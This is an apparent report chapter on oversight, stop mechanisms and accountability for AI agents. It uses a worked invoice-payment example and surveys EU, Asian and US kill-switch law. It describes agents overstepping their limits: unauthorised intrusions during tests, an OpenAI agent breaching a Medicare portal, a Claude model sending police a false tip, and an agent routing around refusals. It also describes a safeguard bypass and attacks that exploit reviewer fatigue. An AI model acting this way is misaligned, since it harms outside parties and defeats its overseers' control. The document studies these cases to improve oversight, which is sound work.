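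The Boston escalator case is weak evidence that preparing people helps them use a stop in time. After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One incident before the campaign and one after can't show that the campaign made the difference, and the riders in the second incident may also have heard about the death.

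Green's objection is convincing against a general duty to "oversee the system", but weaker against a specific task, such as checking a new bank account against one that the supplier has confirmed by phone. The evidence that narrow tasks help is better than the evidence for rehearsal. An assessor should therefore assume that a human check will catch only the share of errors that people catch in a realistic trial. If reviewers catch 14% of forged invoices in the trial, the loss estimate should assume that the other 86% get through.

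### Stop first, then call a person

A system that stops itself and then asks a person what to do doesn't have to rely on a fast human response. Anthropic describes this design in Claude Code, where an automated check can block the agent's actions. When the check blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, the process ends.

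In the payments example, the monitor should hold payments as soon as it raises the alarm. Suppose it detects the forged invoices after 5 minutes, as before. The company has already lost 240,000 euros, but it keeps almost all of the 168,000 euros that would have left while the operator decided and the stop took effect. During the 3 minutes the operator takes to decide, 72 payments are delayed instead of sent.

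The hold should cover every payment affected by the alarm, because refusing one request may not end the attempt. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests from an agent, which then continued with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still staying within the intended limit.

Some systems can't safely stop at once, and car regulation offers a model for them. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control the speed of a car on certain roads. When such a system signals the driver to take over and the driver doesn't respond, it normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it begins stopping the car. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 360 metres in that time, and the system has to keep driving safely throughout.

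The rule gives the person a fixed amount of time and specifies what the machine does when that time runs out. An agent that supports medical treatment needs both, but ten seconds would be too short. Unlike a driver, who is already in the seat, a clinician may be in another room and need several minutes to understand the case.

### Fewer and better alarms

Sending more decisions to a person can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automated filter sent only 64% of the actions to the reviewer, 42% got through.

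The result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, so it isn't evidence of how quickly real people tire. But it does show how an attacker could exploit fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, 50 harmless requests were enough to give a malicious one a 40% chance of approval. A forger could send dozens of small, genuine-looking invoices from new suppliers before the one that matters. If the number of requests suddenly rises, the gateway should hold the extra payments so that reviewers don't have to work faster.

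In the payments example, about 14 payments an hour go to first-time accounts and need a person's approval, so a reviewer would reach 50 requests in about three and a half hours. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after their first 50 requests. Payment reviewers may do better because they have more time for each request, but rotating them every two hours would be an easy precaution.

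Reducing the number of requests would help more. If the bank could automatically confirm that nine in ten new accounts belonged to the named supplier, reviewers would see between one and two requests an hour. Each request should show the new account beside the supplier's confirmed one and highlight any difference, so that the reviewer doesn't have to work out what to check.

With so few requests, approval fatigue is unlikely, but the reviewer could lose vigilance instead. Automatic payment holds reduce that risk because nobody has to watch a screen to keep the money safe, so the reviewer can do other work until an alarm sounds.

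### Staffing and practice

The deployer should decide how many reviewers to employ based on how quickly they must respond, as well as on the total amount of work. Suppose that all 14 or so requests an hour still go to people and each takes 5 minutes. That makes 72 minutes of work an hour, so two reviewers could keep up, but requests arrive irregularly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and handling times, 45% of requests would have to wait because both reviewers were busy. With a third reviewer, 14% would have to wait.

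An ordinary approval can wait a few minutes, but an emergency cannot. Each shift should therefore have one person who answers alarms and urgent calls and is not also responsible for clearing the approval queue.

How well an agent identifies doubtful cases also affects how many reviewers are needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 24 payments a minute, that would mean more than two extra reviews every minute. A deployer that compares only the agents' accuracy could badly underestimate how many reviewers it needs.

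People will hear about some problems that haven't triggered a monitor, as when a supplier phones to report a forged invoice. The operator must then stop the system before the ten-minute hold on outgoing payments ends. If the call comes 5 minutes after the first forged payment enters the queue, and the stop takes half a minute to work, the operator has 4.5 minutes to answer, decide and press the button. A short average response time isn't enough, because if operators usually take 3 minutes but need 6 in one case out of ten, some money will leave in that tenth case. A second person must be ready to take the call when the first is away or busy.

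Operators should practise deciding when to stop the system as well as pressing the button. They can work through a short, realistic case in which a supplier disputes an account number, the evidence is incomplete and a manager wants the payments to continue. They should know the 5% threshold beforehand. Aviation has also introduced automated, hard-to-ignore warnings about unstable approaches. The payment alarm could similarly show which threshold the system has crossed and recommend a stop, so that operators don't have to remember the rule under pressure.

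## Mapping who is accountable for what

Even a well-prepared operator can act only on problems they know about and parts of the system they control. In the payments example, other companies run the model, the servers and the bank's interface. One of them may be the first to notice a fault that only another can stop. An accountability map settles who would do what before release, so nobody has to work it out while money is leaving.

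### Drawing up the map

The deployer can draw up the map in four steps:

1. List every party that controls part of the system or could suffer from its mistakes, with a contact who answers at any hour.
2. List the hazards, and estimate how long people have to act on each before the harm becomes hard to undo.
3. For each hazard, record who can stop it, who may, who must, who would notice it and who answers for the harm.
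4. Check whether each hazard is covered, repair the gaps, and repeat the exercise when a supplier, tool or contract changes.

A party *can* stop a hazard if it has the technical means, and *may* stop it if it has the authority. It *must* stop it if a contract, a company policy or the law obliges it to. The party that *answers* for the harm explains it to the people affected and puts it right. These roles often belong to different parties. For example, a supplier might be the first to notice a missing payment but have no means of stopping the agents.

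A hazard is covered only if one party can act, may act and would know in time, or if several parties meet these conditions between them and have tested the link that connects them. "In time" means that:

time to notice + time to pass on the message and decide + time to act ≤ time available

The link needs testing because messages get lost. If a warning has to pass through three people, and each passes it on nine times in ten, it arrives only 73% of the time.

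The payments example involves eight parties:

| Party | In the payments example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company whose model the agents use | The model and access to it |
| Agent developer | The software firm that built the agents and their harness | The agents' code and default settings |
| Tool supplier | The bank, whose interface is the payment tool | Whether a credential works |
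| Cloud provider | The company that rents out the servers | The host and its network |
| Deployer | The company that pays the invoices | The gateway, permissions and caps |
| Operator | The person on duty in accounts | The pause and stop buttons |
| User | The employee who submits invoices | Their own requests |
| Affected outsider | A supplier waiting for its money | Nothing in the system |

The next table applies the procedure to five hazards.

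| Hazard | Can stop it | May | Must | Would notice | Answers for the harm | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoices name new accounts | Operator, bank | Operator | Operator | Monitor, within 5 minutes | Deployer | Yes: stopping takes 8.5 minutes, and the gateway holds payments for 10 |
| The harness pays an invoice twice after a restart | Bank, by rejecting the repeated reference | Bank | Bank, by contract | Bank, at once | Deployer, which can claim from the agent developer | Yes |
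| The model developer releases a version that behaves differently | Deployer, by keeping the tested version | Deployer | Deployer | Harness, which checks the version on every call | Deployer | Yes, while the tested version remains available |
| A monitor wrongly holds an honest supplier's money | Operator | Operator | Operator | Supplier, who phones | Deployer | Yes: staff have tested the number day and night |
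| A thief uses a copied bank credential | Bank; operator, through the bank's portal | Operator | Operator | Bank, within 5 minutes | Disputed | No |

In the last row, the thief has copied the credential from the gateway and sends payments straight to the bank, bypassing the ten-minute hold, the caps and the monitor. The bank's fraud software detects requests from an unfamiliar network address. But under the contract, the bank may suspend a credential only when the company tells it to, so it emails the address the company gave when opening the account. That address is a shared inbox, which staff next read at 08:00.

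If the email arrives at 22:00, the thief has another ten hours, enough to take 2.88 million euros even at a tenth of the system's normal rate. The bank knows about the theft and could stop it but isn't authorized to, and the operator, which has both the authority and the means, doesn't know about it.

The bank could phone the operator instead, which would shorten the link but still depend on someone answering. It would be better to give the bank standing authority to suspend the credential whenever requests come from an unfamiliar address. The bank would then have the knowledge, ability and authority to act, so no link would be needed. At the same slow rate, the thief would get about 24,000 euros in the five minutes before the bank noticed. A false alarm would cost about 5,000 euros, the same as any other needless stop in this example.

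### Duties between companies and inside them

Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 for an international exchange on AI safety produced guidance that divides the duties between companies. The main ones are:

| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Provide proof of which model is running; announce material changes to it; test it against attacks before release |
| Agent developer | Build stops and overrides outside the agent's reasoning; build the system that issues credentials; log tool calls and their results; build the screens on which people approve actions |
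| Cloud provider | Run agents in isolated environments; tie credentials to those environments so that stolen ones don't work elsewhere |
| Deployer | Decide which warning signs trigger which response; manage credentials; protect the logs and act on alerts; choose which actions need approval |

The guidance has no separate list for tool suppliers or affected outsiders. In the payments example, that leaves out the bank, which was the only party to notice the thief. Some shared duties could also fall to more than one party. For example, the duty to reverse an agent's effects falls to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. An assessor should not accept "or both" in a map, because each company could reasonably wait for the other to act.

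The World Economic Forum's playbook divides responsibility for an agent within one organisation. It requires named people to own five decisions: what the agent is for, how much authority it gets, whether its risks are acceptable, how people supervise its consequential actions, and whether to approve material changes. The owner of the deployment remains accountable for its results. Experts in the agent's area of work define acceptable performance, and risk, compliance and legal staff approve the delegation. Human supervisors step in when the agent reaches a boundary, and personnel staff adjust training and incentives.

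A deployer needs both divisions of responsibility. If it used only the playbook's, it would know which manager accepted the risk of forged invoices but might have nobody to call at the bank. The Singapore guidance alone makes "the deployer" responsible for acting on alerts, without specifying which employee must be on call. The playbook also treats developers as colleagues of the people who use the agent, so a company that buys its agents from a software firm has to put the developers' duties in a contract.

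If responsibility follows technical control, an unpaid supplier may have to find out whether the model, the harness or the bank failed. It's fairer to make the deployer answer to the supplier first, since it chose the system and profits from it, and then let it recover the cost from whichever company was at fault.

### Records that show who did what

After a loss, the parties need evidence that they each did what the map required. If all five payment agents share one credential, the bank's records show only that the company made a payment. Giving each agent its own identity, which a reliable stop already requires, solves this, provided the records also show which version of the model each agent ran.

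An agent's identifier doesn't show whose authority the agent was using. Many agents log in as the user, so the log records an agent's payment as the user's, even if the user never saw it. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, recommends "on-behalf-of" delegation instead. The agent's credential then identifies both the agent and the person it acts for.

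In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose using three digitally signed tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token connects them and states what the agent may do and when that permission expires. The service that receives a request checks the signatures and limits before acting on it.

They also propose translating permissions from ordinary language into exact access rules. For example, "pay routine invoices" might become a list of approved accounts and a maximum of 5,000 euros. Someone has to check the translation, because "routine" could mean several things and the signature proves only that the user granted the permission.

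The delegation's time limit matters when people leave. Suppose an employee submits invoices at 16:00 and leaves the company at 17:00. If the delegation never expires, a sub-agent could still make payments in that employee's name a week later. The deployer should decide beforehand whether unfinished work then stops, passes to a colleague or waits for new authorisation.

People also need to know that nobody has altered the log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, a short code calculated from its text. If someone changes the amount in entry 40, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 41. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate the fingerprints in every later entry, so the system should send the latest fingerprint every hour to an outsider, such as the company's auditor. Entries more than an hour old are then hard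 to change without detection.

This protects a log entry only after the system has written it. If the harness records a false reason for a cancelled payment, the log will preserve that false reason. A model's account of why it acted can also be inaccurate, so investigators should give more weight to the record of its tool calls.

Suppose a supplier complains that 2,000 euros never arrived. Staff can follow the payment back:

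1. The bank's statement shows the payment's unique reference and the account that received the money.
2. The reference leads to an entry in the gateway's log with the exact request, the time and the identifier of the third sub-agent.
3. That sub-agent's credential, valid from 14:00 to 14:15, shows that the orchestrator delegated this invoice to it on behalf of a named employee.
4. The orchestrator's log contains the invoice and the employee's original request.
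5. The account was new, so the gateway also recorded who approved the payment, when, and what the approval screen showed.
6. The record of system changes shows who designed that screen and which manager accepted it.

The staff find that the invoice was forged. The reviewer checked the amount and the purchase order, which were correct, but the screen didn't show the account number the supplier had confirmed. If the trail ended at step 5, the company would probably blame the reviewer. The last step shows that a manager had accepted a screen on which the reviewer couldn't see the fraud.

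Good records are only useful if somebody reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed some tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those tests in August while preparing records for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Nobody had looked at the evidence of it for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

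### Two outsiders who heard too late

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved both public and non-public data, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

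Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Stage | Time | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal report | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, in stored records |
| From the internal report to the first email | At least 29 days | OpenAI's security team |
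| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | Services Australia, which runs the portal |

OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. It then emailed a public address for reporting security problems. Services Australia's security team checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The team took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it only when the Prime Minister's office did.

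Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for how it handled the response.

The portal's owner had the ability and authority to close the weakness in June, but didn't know about it. Most of the delay was at OpenAI. Answering email faster would have saved only a day or two out of 92, so a deployer that tests only whether its contacts respond would miss the larger problem. It also has to find out how quickly each party would notice a problem that needs reporting.

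The other outsider was the Philadelphia Police Department. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's report, notes that the page contained no description.

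Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it, and they called the delay unacceptable. They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

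The spam label limited the harm, but it also meant that no police officer saw the tip, so none could complain. Even an officer who had read it couldn't have known that an AI agent wrote it. Signed web requests would help with that. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests, so a website can verify where they come from and could hold or reject them.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is the right response when the "would notice" column is empty, because an agent should not be able to make a mistake that nobody would notice in time.

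Both agents were being tested at the companies that developed them, so these cases are weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary deployer would warn an outsider. A small company might well be slower, since it may have nobody to review its agents' old records.

### Whether anyone is responsible

Some philosophers doubt that an accountability map can always identify someone who deserves blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the common view that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The maker of a learning machine can't foresee what it will learn, and its operator may not be able to either. The machine itself isn't a moral agent. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

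The payment agents don't fit his description exactly, because their models usually stay fixed while they work. But nobody wrote out their steps in advance, and neither developer could predict which forged invoice would deceive the agents. So the argument also applies to them if responsibility requires predicting the particular mistake.

That premise is the weakest part of the argument. A deployer doesn't know which invoices an agent will get wrong, but it knows the agent will get some wrong, and it chooses how many payments to allow and how much to check. People are ordinarily responsible for carelessly taking a known kind of risk, even if they couldn't predict the particular accident. Deborah Johnson adds in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because it depends on how people assign responsibility. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There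 Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding someone responsible can also mean demanding an explanation or a change in behaviour, not just blaming them.

Matthias's argument is stronger when the kind of harm is new. Before the summer of 2026, few people would have expected OpenAI's test agents to organise themselves as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. But this excuse did not last long, because OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board two weeks before the break-in.

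*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, makes the dispute easier to settle by separating four problems. Nobody may deserve blame, nobody may be able to explain what happened, citizens may have no way to call public bodies to account, or nobody may feel obliged to prevent the harm. An accountability map mainly addresses the last problem, and good records help with explanations. Neither can identify a person to blame if nobody deserves it, but a supplier doesn't need to blame anyone to seek the return of its 2,000 euros.

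Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had earlier asked what people must do to keep responsibility for an autonomous system. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a supplier's disputed account is a reason to withhold money, the system stops paying that account when a dispute arises.
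- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or running the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A payments system with good caps and an informed manager could meet both without anyone watching it. But a system could fail both even with someone clicking "approve" every few seconds, if that person clicks regardless of the facts and doesn't know how the agents choose accounts.

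The conditions are hard to measure. People disagree about which reasons count; for example, the finance department may want speed and the supplier may want care. An assessor can still test particular cases, such as by entering a disputed account and checking whether the payments stop. To check tracing, the assessor can ask the responsible manager to explain what the agents could do if the gateway failed.

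### A named person or a scapegoat

Naming someone as accountable can make matters worse if that person has little control over the system. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. They show how the pattern arises but not how common it is.

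She also discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also cut the staff in each test car from two to one and did too little to keep the remaining person attentive. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

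The driver was partly to blame, since her whole job was to watch the road and the investigators named her inattention as the immediate cause. But people predictably lose vigilance in that job, and Uber was better able to prevent this than she was. Punishing only the driver gives other companies little reason to keep two people in the car.

There is also evidence for holding people to account. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a computer-based flight task that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the others. This was a laboratory task, and participants had the information they needed to catch the errors. Accountability can make people check more carefully, but it can't help a reviewer whose screen doesn't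 show the supplier's confirmed account.

A named person can fairly be held accountable for a hazard only if they can stop it, are allowed to stop it and would know about it in time. The rest of their row in the map shows whether they meet these conditions. If they don't, they are merely exposed to blame, and the deployer should change the system or choose someone else. For example, the night operator can't fairly be accountable for all payments at 24 payments a minute. The operator can fairly be accountable for responding to an alarm within three minutes, as long as the alarm works and nobody has assigned them other urgent work.

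The person who answers for the system as a whole should have the power to change it. When Australian lawmakers questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October, the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He was senior enough to announce new measures, and the staff who ran the tests were not left to take the blame. But Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, also points out that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent.

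For the payments system, the head of accounts payable is a reasonable choice if the job includes the right to slow the agents down or refuse their release. The deployer should keep a signed record of what that person asked for and received. If the head of accounts payable asks for a third reviewer and the finance director refuses, the map should name the finance director as the person who accepted the risk.

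## Checking the legal duties to be able to stop

The accountability map records the duties that the parties have agreed to. The law can add others that they can't sign away. For each legal duty, an assessor has to find out whom it binds, whether it covers this agent, and when it takes effect. As of December 2026, the EU has postponed its main duties on stopping AI systems, and the proposals in the US Congress have not become law.

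### Which agents the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act's duties to be able to stop a system apply only to high-risk systems. The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. An annex lists the high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk.

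| Agent's task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rank job applicants | Yes | The annex lists recruitment |
| Score a private customer's credit | Yes | The annex lists credit scoring of individuals |
| Control a safety function in a power grid | Yes | The annex lists critical infrastructure |
| Look for financial fraud | Usually not | The credit-scoring entry exempts fraud detection |
| Write software for a company's website | Usually not | The annex has no such entry |
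| Pay supplier invoices | Usually not | The annex has no such entry |

The Act therefore doesn't require the payments system to have a stop button, even though the system can move 48,000 euros a minute. The Act mainly protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, more than companies' money.

If the company also let the agents decide which self-employed customers may buy on credit, that use would probably be high-risk. Article 25 can also make a company responsible as the provider of an agent it didn't build. This can happen if the company ranks job applicants with a general-purpose agent that its maker did not intend for high-risk use.

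### What the provider and the deployer must do

The Act's "provider" is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. In the payments example, that is the agent developer. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a high-risk system to let the people overseeing it intervene, or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article sets no time limit, so an assessor still needs a specific requirement like the one for the payments system.

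Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use and inform the provider and the authorities. A company that buys a system with a good stop button but gives the night shift no authority to press it would breach Article 26, even if the provider had met its own duty under Article 14.

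Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months can be too short, since one of the four incidents in which Claude entered other organisations' systems was discovered only after about seven months. Breaching these duties can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

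None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though this exemption doesn't cover systems for public authorities. An agent that gains new tools every few months may not stay exempt for long.

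### When a stop fails and someone is hurt

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect much sooner, covering products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to show that the maker was careless.

Suppose an agent that controls the hot water in a care home fails to stop when told to, and the water scalds a resident. A court will presume that the product was defective if it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. Once Article 14 applies, a missing or broken stop in a high-risk system could be such a breach, and records of stop tests would be important evidence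 for either side.

The maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the resident, and it remains liable for defects that its updates introduce. The directive exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. But a firm that builds an open-source harness into a commercial agent is liable for the harness's faults, including those Khan found that let actions go ahead during a pause.

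The directive would not help the deployer of the payments system, because it compensates people, not companies, for injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If a failed stop lets another 24 payments go to forgers, the deployer's claim for 48,000 euros depends on national law and its contract with the agent developer. If that contract caps the developer's liability at 20,000 euros, the deployer will normally bear the other 28,000. The deployer should therefore negotiate a contract that includes the 60-second and 12-payment limits, the right to see test results, and a cap that reflects what a failed stop could cost.

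### Forty instruments and two Asian laws

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, the EU, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding stop requirements. A binding rule about what a developer must build before release doesn't give anyone the authority to halt an agent that is already doing harm. None of the forty fully settles how the parties should coordinate a stop or what they must preserve.

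The survey covers only laws written for AI, so it understates what governments can do. Courts and agencies can also use general powers over trade, product safety or fraud.

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" from outside the system. Under Article 60, the head of a central government agency may request one to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Forged invoices would not justify a request, because they don't threaten anyone's life or body.

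Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension or withdrawal themselves. A serious incident can include significant damage to property, so a large payment fraud is more likely to fall under Vietnam's law than Korea's. A deployer with agents in both countries should record both contacts in its accountability map, because either government could issue an order.

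### Proposals in the United States

The most detailed American proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). It would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off particular users and shut the system down. The bill would cover a company only if it offered others a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and had earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The deployer of the payment agents would have no duties under the bill, but the developer of the agents' model might.

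After a serious incident, the department could order proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and could expect an answer within five days, but the order would remain in force. It could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no conditions for a restart.

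The bill counts it as an incident when an AI system changes its safety restrictions without authorisation, even if nobody is harmed, but it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill might therefore not have covered it. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, but the draft dates from 13 July, more than a week before the disclosure.

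Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The largest developers might find it cheaper to pay the penalty for a few days than to stop, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it.

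Senate bill 5417 appears to be Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. In September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, as Touchberry reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026). Paul cited the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an opinion piece that supports Paul.

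*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists two more House bills from the same month. One has the same name as Kennedy's bill. The other, the Stop Rogue AI Act, concerns agents directly and would have the US standards institute, NIST, develop standards and best practices for controlling them.

California has gone no further than recommendations. Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 didn't create a kill switch or a power to use one, though it is often described as a kill-switch order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists an emergency shutoff among "proposals under consideration". The order revived parts of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). That bill would have required developers to be able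 to carry out a "full shutdown".

The recommendations followed on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies should have verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra supports putting a shutdown power into law.

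Congress could still limit what California does. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but had not published a new text by late November.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government had already stopped two AI models without a law written for the purpose. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use, but Fable 5 had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

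Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the legal process for doing so should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

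The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, so the authority behind it is hard to assess. An executive order issued the week before addressed the risks of advanced AI but did not specify who could halt a system, and it expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval before release. Later that month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That delay rested on voluntary agreements, so in practice the government could influence two leading companies without a law on stopping AI systems.

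The directive legally targeted foreign users, but the only control Anthropic could apply in time also cut off Americans. A company that can block access by account, country and type of use can limit the damage from such an order. The House bill would require some of these controls, namely the ability to suspend particular accounts, users and patterns of use.

Companies that used the models lost access to them despite having done nothing wrong. Full access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. If the payments system had relied on Fable 5 with no alternative, about 657,000 payments would have been late. The 90 minutes' notice would have been enough time for only 2,160 payments.

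A deployer should therefore keep a backup model that has passed the same tests as the main one, or enough staff to pay urgent invoices by hand. But if someone ordered a stop because the payment agents themselves were dangerous, an automatic switch to the backup would keep them running. When the main model becomes unavailable, the gateway should hold payments until the operator knows why. Switching to the backup should then count as a restart and require the same two signatures.

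### Should a government be able to order a stop?

The case for a public power starts with developers' incentives. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because shutting down disrupts their operations and hurts their competitive position. A supporter of the House bill adds, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

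The earlier formula for when to stop shows how large the problem could be. Suppose a shutdown costs a developer 5 million euros and, if the danger is real, saves outsiders 95 million. A developer that counted the outsiders' loss in full would stop at a 5% chance of harm. One that expected to pay only a fifth of that loss would wait until the chance reached about 21%.

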